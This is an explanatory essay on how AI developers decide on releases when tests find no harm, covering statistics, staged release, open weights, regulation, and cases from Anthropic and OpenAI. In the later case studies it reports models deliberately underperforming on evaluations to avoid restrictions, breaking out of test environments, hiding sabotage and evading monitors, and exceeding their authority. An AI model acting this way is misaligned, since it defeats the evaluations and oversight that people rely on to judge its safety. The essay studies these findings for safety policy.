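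If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must be below 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent, to justify release. Kaur uses this rule to calculate how many clean trials a developer needs. A developer who starts at even odds needs a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. In the table, an unsafe model has the harm rate at the top of the column, and a safe one has half that rate.

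| Starting odds that the model is unsafe | L | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 0.1% | Harm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Even | 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | 184,193 |

One harmful answer doesn't have to prevent release. An unsafe model is twice as likely as a safe one to give it, so the answer doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. If the unsafe model's harm rate is 1 percent, it takes 138 more clean answers to offset this, which raises the requirement from 915 trials to 1,053.

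Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that because these models are general-purpose, no one can credibly identify the costs of the two mistakes. That is a reasonable objection to any precise value of L. But the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of L. Multiplying L by 100 doubles that number in the table, while making the harm ten times rarer multiplies it by ten. At a harm rate of 1 percent and even odds, someone who puts L at a million needs 2,743 clean trials, so 3,000 would be enough for both that person and someone who puts L at 100.

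The starting odds are easier to abuse. A developer that thinks the odds are already 1 to 200 can release the model without testing it. Developers should therefore write down their starting odds, and the reasons for them, before they see any results.

The table also assumes that every clean trial adds new evidence. If a dangerous model has a 15 percent chance of recognising every test, as in the earlier example of three clean results, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.15. If the prior odds are even, clean results of this kind could not justify release for any L above about 6.7.

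People can also disagree about L because delays and bad releases affect them differently. A developer loses revenue during a delay, but much of the harm from a bad release falls on others. If L is 100 for society and the developer would bear only 5 percent of the harm, its own L is 5, and it would accept 320 clean trials instead of 915. Regulators may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame them for a disaster but seldom notices when a useful product arrives late.

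### Comparison with an existing model

Instead of choosing an acceptable harm rate, a developer can also compare a new model with one that people already use. Medical researchers make this kind of comparison in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. They first choose a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse they will allow the new treatment to be. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference between the treatments rules out its being worse by more than the margin.

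A strict margin requires a very large test. Suppose the existing model has a harm rate of 1 percent and the developer will tolerate 1.1 percent. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, the developer needs about 122,000 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is within the margin. If the developer will tolerate 1.5 percent, about 4,900 prompts are enough. (Both figures use a standard approximation and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.)

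This gives researchers a reason to choose wide margins. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined 174 medical trials. In trials where the outcome was success or failure, the median margin allowed the success rate to fall by up to ten percentage points. In the paper's simulations, a treatment that passed was really worse than the standard one a median of 56 percent of the time.

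That figure depends on their assumption that 69 percent of the new treatments were worse to begin with. It also counts a treatment as worse even if the difference is trivial. When they assumed that half of the new treatments were worse, an average of 36 percent of those that passed were worse, so the trials removed some inferior treatments but failed to screen out many others.

A bad test is also easier to pass, because the models will look equally safe if the judge misses most harmful answers or both models recognise the test. *Through the looking glass*, an article about non-inferiority trials, explains that such trials have no internal check on whether they could have detected a difference. European drug regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where possible. Giving patients a placebo can be unethical, but AI testers can add a positive control without endangering patients.

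Mix-ups between the groups have a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing the new treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to as much as 8 to 10 percent. An AI test has the same problem when a service sometimes answers with the wrong model, as one did in Gringras's study.

### What would happen without the model

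The marginal-risk argument also relies on comparison, because it concerns how much a model adds to existing dangers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reason in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. This argument is strong when the alternative really is equivalent, because withholding the model would then protect hardly anyone while depriving honest users of its benefits.

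How strong a clean result must be depends on the baseline. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, 10 percent with an existing model, and 11 percent with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by one percentage point over the existing model and by six over the internet alone. If the existing model will remain available, the decision to release the new one should be based on the one-point increase. The six-point increase is more useful for deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous.

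*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the world without language models as its baseline, and estimates that baseline from historical cases and experts' judgements. It notes that this doesn't work the same way for loss of control over an AI system, because that scenario has no baseline without AI.

A rival's comparable model may also be withdrawn. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it hosts, but can't effectively withdraw published weights. If a developer publishes weights because a rival's hosted model is just as capable, the rival could withdraw its model a month later, leaving the developer's as the only one available.

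### How small steps add up

If developers always compare a new model with the latest one, small increases in risk can accumulate, a problem medical researchers call biocreep. Suppose each of ten successive releases is allowed a harm rate up to 10 percent higher than the one before. If every release uses the full allowance, a harm rate of 1 percent grows to about 2.6 percent (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6), even though every model passed its comparison.

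An obvious remedy is to compare every new treatment with the same one, as *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends for antibiotics. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, tested this and other policies in simulations of diagnostic software that its manufacturer keeps updating. They scored each version on the share of sick people it detected and the share of healthy people it correctly cleared, with a margin of five percentage points on each measure.

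In one simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update was within the margin of the one before, but both measures fell by 1.25 points every two updates. Comparing each version only with the last approved one consistently let the software deteriorate.

The policy of comparing each version only with the original performed about as badly as approving everything when the software improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. A version could lose most of the improvements and still pass, as long as it was not much worse than the original.

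Feng and colleagues controlled the drift by requiring each version to pass against all the versions approved before it. If one release of an AI model lowers the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a 10 percent margin allows the next release a harm rate of up to 0.55 percent, rather than 1.1 percent. When every update was a large improvement, the stricter policies approved updates more slowly, and one of them ended with versions about 4 percent worse than those from comparing only with the latest version. The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same, whereas people keep finding new uses for AI models.

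Total harm can grow even at a stable harm rate if more people use the models. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, as well as each release.

### Releases that fit the evidence

A developer with too little evidence for a full release can often make a limited one. The developer can give only some users access, switch off some functions, monitor what happens, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

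Limiting a release to fewer users doesn't by itself improve the balance of risks and benefits. If a developer admits a random tenth of its customers, it may cut the harm and the benefits by the same factor, which leaves L unchanged. It is better to choose users who are less likely to misuse the model or who will gain more from it, such as vetted security teams for a model that is good at hacking. Likewise, the developer should switch off the functions that add the most danger for the least benefit. If the model behaves well in conversation but nobody has tested it thoroughly as an agent, the developer can release the chatbot first and delay the agent.

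Monitoring and withdrawal lower L by shortening the time in which an unsafe model can do harm. Suppose an unsafe model does the same amount of harm each month, and L is 100 if it stays in use for a full year. The table shows how many clean trials the developer needs, starting from even odds and assuming a harm rate of 1 percent.

| What the developer does after release | L | Clean trials needed |
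|---|---|---|
| Never withdraws an unsafe model | 100 | 915 |
| Notices half of all unsafe models and withdraws them after a month | 54 | 793 |
| Notices every unsafe model and withdraws it after a month | 8.3 | 421 |

Good monitoring therefore helps a lot, but the benefit is small if it misses half the problems. The example also assumes that the harm builds up gradually. If somebody uses the model to start an epidemic in the first week, withdrawing the model in the fourth won't help much.

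A developer also needs safeguards ready for when monitoring finds a problem. In a post published by METR, a senior researcher on the eight-week laboratory trial advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Filters against help with biological weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts only after a bad result may have to choose between a long suspension and a long period of elevated risk.

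Each stage of a staged release should be able to reveal a reason to stop. A pilot with 3,000 uses and no harm rules out harm rates above about 0.1 percent, provided that the developer would have noticed any harm. The pilot is too small to test for a danger that occurs once in a million uses, so if that is the developer's concern, it only delays the full release.

### Weights that nobody can take back

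In the example with good monitoring, 421 clean trials leave the odds that the model is unsafe at about 0.12, or an 11 percent chance. That is just low enough to justify hosting the model if the developer will withdraw it within a month if it proves unsafe. It is far too high to justify publishing the same model's weights if L is 100 in that case.

The model people run may also differ from the one that produced the clean result. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that attackers can get the model itself to write those examples. Ordinary users don't need the skill to do this, because one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model.

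Developers who plan to publish weights should therefore test what a skilled attacker could turn the model into. Tse and colleagues recommend that testers try to retrain the model for dangerous tasks and edit its weights directly. They also describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as one of the most durable defences, because attackers can't reactivate knowledge the model never had. But filtering doesn't stop the model from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

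If someone finds a better method of attack a year after a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer can only offer a new version and hope that people switch to it, which attackers have no reason to do.

Publishing weights also has large benefits. Researchers can study the model's internal workings, hospitals can run it without sending patient records to another company, and defenders can adapt it to protect their own systems. These benefits make a needless delay more harmful, which lowers L. If they made the delay ten times as harmful, L would fall from 100 to 10, and from even odds 458 clean trials would be enough at a harm rate of 1 percent. People who agree about the dangers can therefore still disagree about publishing weights because they weigh the benefits differently.

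However, a developer that hosts a model can publish the weights later, but it can't undo publication. If it waits for better evidence, it loses only the benefits of publishing sooner. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released its model GLM-5.3 in this order. It gave access to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights last.

### Who has to prove what

People often can't agree on L or the starting odds, and the relevant tests may not exist. The release decision then depends on the default. Some people would allow release until somebody demonstrates harm, and others would prohibit it until the developer demonstrates safety.

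One argument for restricting a model only after it has demonstrably caused harm is that nobody can prove a complete absence of harm. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would require innovators to show that an innovation "does not cause harm". Officials who applied this standard literally could block any model. Delay also harms people, such as patients who would have benefited from a better diagnosis, but they are hard to identify and rarely complain.

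Early rules may also target the wrong problem. FEE's *Don’t Follow Europe by Over-Regulating AI* (2026) argues that lawmakers should see what people use AI for before they decide on penalties for damage. ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* gives the example of the video recorder. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled that possible misuse was not enough reason to ban it, and a home entertainment industry followed. Lawmakers could have restricted video recorders later if they had turned out badly. The case is therefore a good model for visible, limited harms, but a poor one for published weights that might help someone make a biological weapon.

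The opposite view draws on the precautionary principle. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), which opposes the principle, quotes a well-known version from a 1998 conference that calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even when some causes and effects "are not fully established scientifically". This version is weaker than the Hawaii bill's wording because it allows action without proof of harm but doesn't require proof of safety.

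The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they control the evidence. They choose the tests, hold the transcripts and earn the profits, while many of the people at risk never agreed to take part. If others have to prove harm, a developer can gain by not looking for it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. It also describes how tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

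A record without failures can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If the missions are treated as independent trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 percent.

Those who put the burden of proof on developers can answer the objection that no one can prove a model harmless by asking only for an upper bound on the harm rate that is below a stated limit. A developer can meet that standard for common harms, but not when the limit is one in a million. At that limit, the choice of who bears the burden of proof practically decides whether the developer may release the model. This is the hardest part of the dispute, and more benchmark results won't resolve it.

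Casper and colleagues propose rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they consider it a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models, assessments by independent outsiders, reports on use after release, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting.

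This position is compatible with part of a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 colleagues, which Casper and colleagues criticise for setting vague goals. The article called for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and a duty to report incidents does not commit a government to anything drastic.

Some opponents fear that reporting will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They also say that the burden is light, since leading companies have already promised to do much of this work. This second argument is less convincing for small developers, which may find an independent assessment expensive.

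Process rules still don't determine whether a company should release a particular model this month. For that, people need to agree on a default, and the difficulty of correcting a mistake seems the best guide. When a developer can detect harm quickly and withdraw the model, it is reasonable to allow release on modest evidence and require careful monitoring. When the harm could be catastrophic or the developer can't withdraw the model, the developer should have to provide the evidence before release. Even if the two sides disagree about how likely a particular test result is, they could agree in advance on what would follow from it. For example, they could agree that the weights will stay private if testers manage to retrain the model for a dangerous task.

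## Release decisions made on findings of no detected harm

In their safety policies, developers describe dangerous capabilities in advance and commit to stricter safeguards for any model that has one. These policies are hard to apply when tests neither demonstrate a capability nor rule it out. Anthropic and OpenAI faced several such cases in 2025 and 2026, and in the cases below they released the model with stricter safeguards. Those safeguards may still not work, and much of the evidence that they do is also that testers found no harm.

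### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 the company released all its models under ASL-2. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people who have basic technical training, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

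Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, mostly on biology. In one trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Average scores were 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for people with Sonnet 4, and 63 percent for people with Opus 4.

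| Test | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the control group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

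Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range, and all participants made critical mistakes. Anthropic still decided that the ratio of 2.53 was too close to the limit. That decision seems right for such a small trial. The margins of error were 13 percentage points in both the control and Opus 4 groups. If these are 95 percent margins, the true ratio could be from about 1.4 to 4.4. Red-teamers from Deloitte also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

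Anthropic concluded that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below it. An inconclusive test therefore led to the same safeguards as a test showing that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

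Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although the evidence for that decision was not clear-cut. By the same calculation, its ratio in the planning trial could be as high as 3.0, also above the acceptable limit. Participants in that trial used an earlier version that was probably less capable than the final one. Both virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. Much of the remaining support for the decision came from Deloitte's red-teamers, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model already in use, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Comparing new models with existing ones can let risk rise gradually, though Anthropic partly guarded against that by measuring success relative to what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

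Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. On automated tests of more advanced biology, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 and could not complete the tasks consistently, even with specialised tools. Outside experts thought it was unlikely to help other experts much in developing new weapons. But Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary, so it was ruling out a danger it had not yet fully defined. In a related decision in September 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

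The ASL-3 label also covers dangers that Anthropic did not test itself. The company ran no chemical evaluations and relied on analysis by government institutes in the UK and the US. An agency of the US Department of Energy tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic did not publish. Readers can check much of the reasoning about biology but have to take the rest on trust.

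The release conditions were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers that block help with these weapons, a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. It designed the safeguards mainly against universal jailbreaks, which work across a long series of dangerous requests, and did not try to stop every leak of a single fact. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic repeated its biology prompts.

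### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, although the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that it reached this level.

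OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each improvement looked minor by itself, but together they could put a model over it.

The tests gave some reason for concern. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, chose ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, because there were only ten questions and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 did.

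Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safety training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work. According to OpenAI's analysis, an attacker would need to use the model over weeks or months, so a few hours of testing could have missed both useful help and more errors.

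Calling the model High made the release depend on safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic monitors. The trained model responded safely to 87.9 percent of difficult prompts written by specialists. The first monitor, which picks out conversations about biology, caught 96 percent of them. The second, which looks for dangerous content, caught 83.8 percent of difficult cases. If these safeguards fail independently, about 2.4 percent of such prompts would produce a harmful answer that the monitors don't catch.

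The 2.4 percent figure is rough because OpenAI tested each layer on different material. But at that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 91 percent chance of at least one success. OpenAI's case for release therefore also depends on banning people who keep trying. Relying on bans is plausible if an attack takes weeks, since repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice. It is less reassuring if an experienced attacker needs only one good answer.

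*Risky Business*, by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI's decision to take precautions without definitive evidence, and also approved of the detailed system card and the use of outside testers. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it released GPT-5, so by then it usually took precautions with models near this threshold.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking capability in February 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It used three tests, one for each skill it had found in past attacks that caused severe harm. In OpenAI's view, a model had to pass all three to be High, but passing them didn't prove that it was. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

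In the system card, OpenAI was uncertain whether the model had reached High. But Fortune (2026) quotes a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the company's "first model that hits 'high'". Someone who read only Altman's post would think the tests had established the capability.

OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High, partly because it didn't perform consistently enough. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, in which a model tries to find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent, so the limit apparently lay between them. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

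The models were further apart on the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so the test measures what the model can do at its best. A model that succeeds in 10 percent of attempts at a scenario would pass it 81 percent of the time. This leniency is useful in a test meant to rule out danger, but 16 failed attempts still don't exclude an occasional success, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 17 percent.

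Outside tests gave a different picture. Irregular, a security company, tested the models on three kinds of hacking challenge.

| Challenge | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 68% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Avoiding detection | 52% | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex tied for the best score on the last of these and trailed at least one other model on the rest. It also solved none of the challenges in a separate set of realistic multi-stage attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the models ran with different supporting software, but these results alone would not have singled out GPT-5.3-Codex as the first dangerous model. OpenAI gave more weight to the worrying results than to the reassuring ones, which is sensible because a success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a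 failure is of what it can't.

At release, OpenAI let anyone who logged in use the model's advanced hacking skills by default, subject to monitoring. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access, and OpenAI could send suspicious requests to a weaker model. OpenAI still had the released model refuse plainly harmful actions such as stealing passwords.

In the same system card, OpenAI ruled out High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. The evidence was that GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as earlier models on one test of engineering work and slightly worse than its predecessor on another. However, Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on biology and chemistry questions, in some cases while reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo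 didn't find this on the two engineering tests, but the finding weakens any conclusion that rests on a low score. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it judges capabilities, so refusals can't make a model look weaker than it is, but that rule would not catch a deliberately wrong answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

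By 1 September, OpenAI had moved from doubt to a positive finding. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In an expert-led assessment, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These successes are much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but OpenAI still had to judge whether they covered enough systems to count as "many".

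Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI began applying stricter controls in August, before it was sure that Astra was Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, which also followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

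If the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the system added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

The decision to release Astra then depended on evidence that its safeguards worked. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of these tests, and Astra in none.

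This null result is more informative than most, because Sol served as a positive control and showed that the traps could detect the behaviour. But the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. The upper bound on Astra's rate would be 9.5 percent with 30 tests and 1 percent with 300. OpenAI had also trained Astra specifically to respect such limits, so it may behave better in situations that resemble its training than in unfamiliar ones.

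OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found these evasions mostly by asking for them, so they don't show how often Astra would evade monitoring otherwise. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended on the written reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

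OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and released Astra with restrictions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the general version could help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but it blocked the creation of exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first, and wider access for defenders was to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. This could happen because the monitors were set to stop doubtful activity.

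The product changed soon after the release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to do harm than a chatbot that someone uses for an hour, so evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other. OpenAI later shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests found a problem that stricter access rules would not have solved, because a model can exceed its authority even when its user is trustworthy.

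### What the written rules require

None of the rules in this table requires a developer to prove that a model is safe.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy in May 2025 | Apply stricter safeguards unless it has determined that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold | A bound on capability |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 | Use safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from High and Critical models | A bound on risk, without a number |
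| EU Code of Practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed only if the model meets them | A bound on risk that the developer chooses |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, follow the framework and report serious incidents | Disclosure, plus keeping one's own promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |

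Emmerson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't specify which tests count. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to define levels of risk in advance and include a safety margin for the limits of their evidence. A null result from a weak test should therefore count for less than one from a strong test. Since each company writes its own criteria, two companies could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

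The Code requires less of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one that has been through the full process. Roughly, the new model must do no worse on relevant safety benchmarks, create no materially different risks, and have no known changes that would make it more dangerous. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code normally requires. This saves effort on minor updates, but it makes the decision depend on benchmarks that may be too small or too narrow to detect a difference.

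California's 2025 law lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. A company can release a model after weak tests if it describes them honestly and follows its published framework. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company writes "we found no evidence of harm" after a test that could hardly have found any, the statement might mislead readers even though it is true, but it is uncertain how a court would rule.

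### Who checks the developer's judgement

A common criticism is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, one internal team wrote the report on Opus 4's capabilities and another criticised it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards.

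*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the time of the Opus 4 release, objects that such policies are voluntary. A company can also rewrite them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, although it gave stronger safeguards as the reason. California's law partly addresses this objection by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and explain material changes to them, but it can't strengthen a weak framework.

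Companies reply that outsiders already take part. Deloitte graded Anthropic's planning trial, SecureBio and Signature Science tested ChatGPT agent, and Irregular and Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic says it shares its complete assessment, including sensitive unpublished results, with its outside testing partners. In each of these evaluations, outsiders produced some of the evidence, but the company set the threshold and drew the conclusion.

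Outside evaluators also depend on the access developers give them. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long search. Its scores on two tests fell below o3's. A reader who saw only those scores might have been reassured, even though the product was no longer working as intended. Evaluators could avoid this if developers gave them a version that stayed the same throughout testing and told them about any changes to the product.

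Outsiders cannot check some claims at all. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the system card, says OpenAI did not make clear whether it had put its own required security controls in place. The review adds that the standard is too vague for anyone outside the company to disprove such a claim. An auditor with access to the company's systems could at least check whether particular controls exist and whether they stop a test attack.

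The companies' record on capabilities is better than critics would predict. With Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex, they assumed a danger that their tests had not established. But this caution was relatively easy, because they had prepared the safeguards in advance and could still release the models. Finding the safeguards inadequate would have hurt them much more, so their incentives are most likely to affect their assessment of the safeguards. OpenAI keeps the full safeguards reports for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex private because attackers could use the details. Outside auditors would therefore add the most by testing the safeguards and reading those reports, with the right to publish whether they agree that the risk is low enough.
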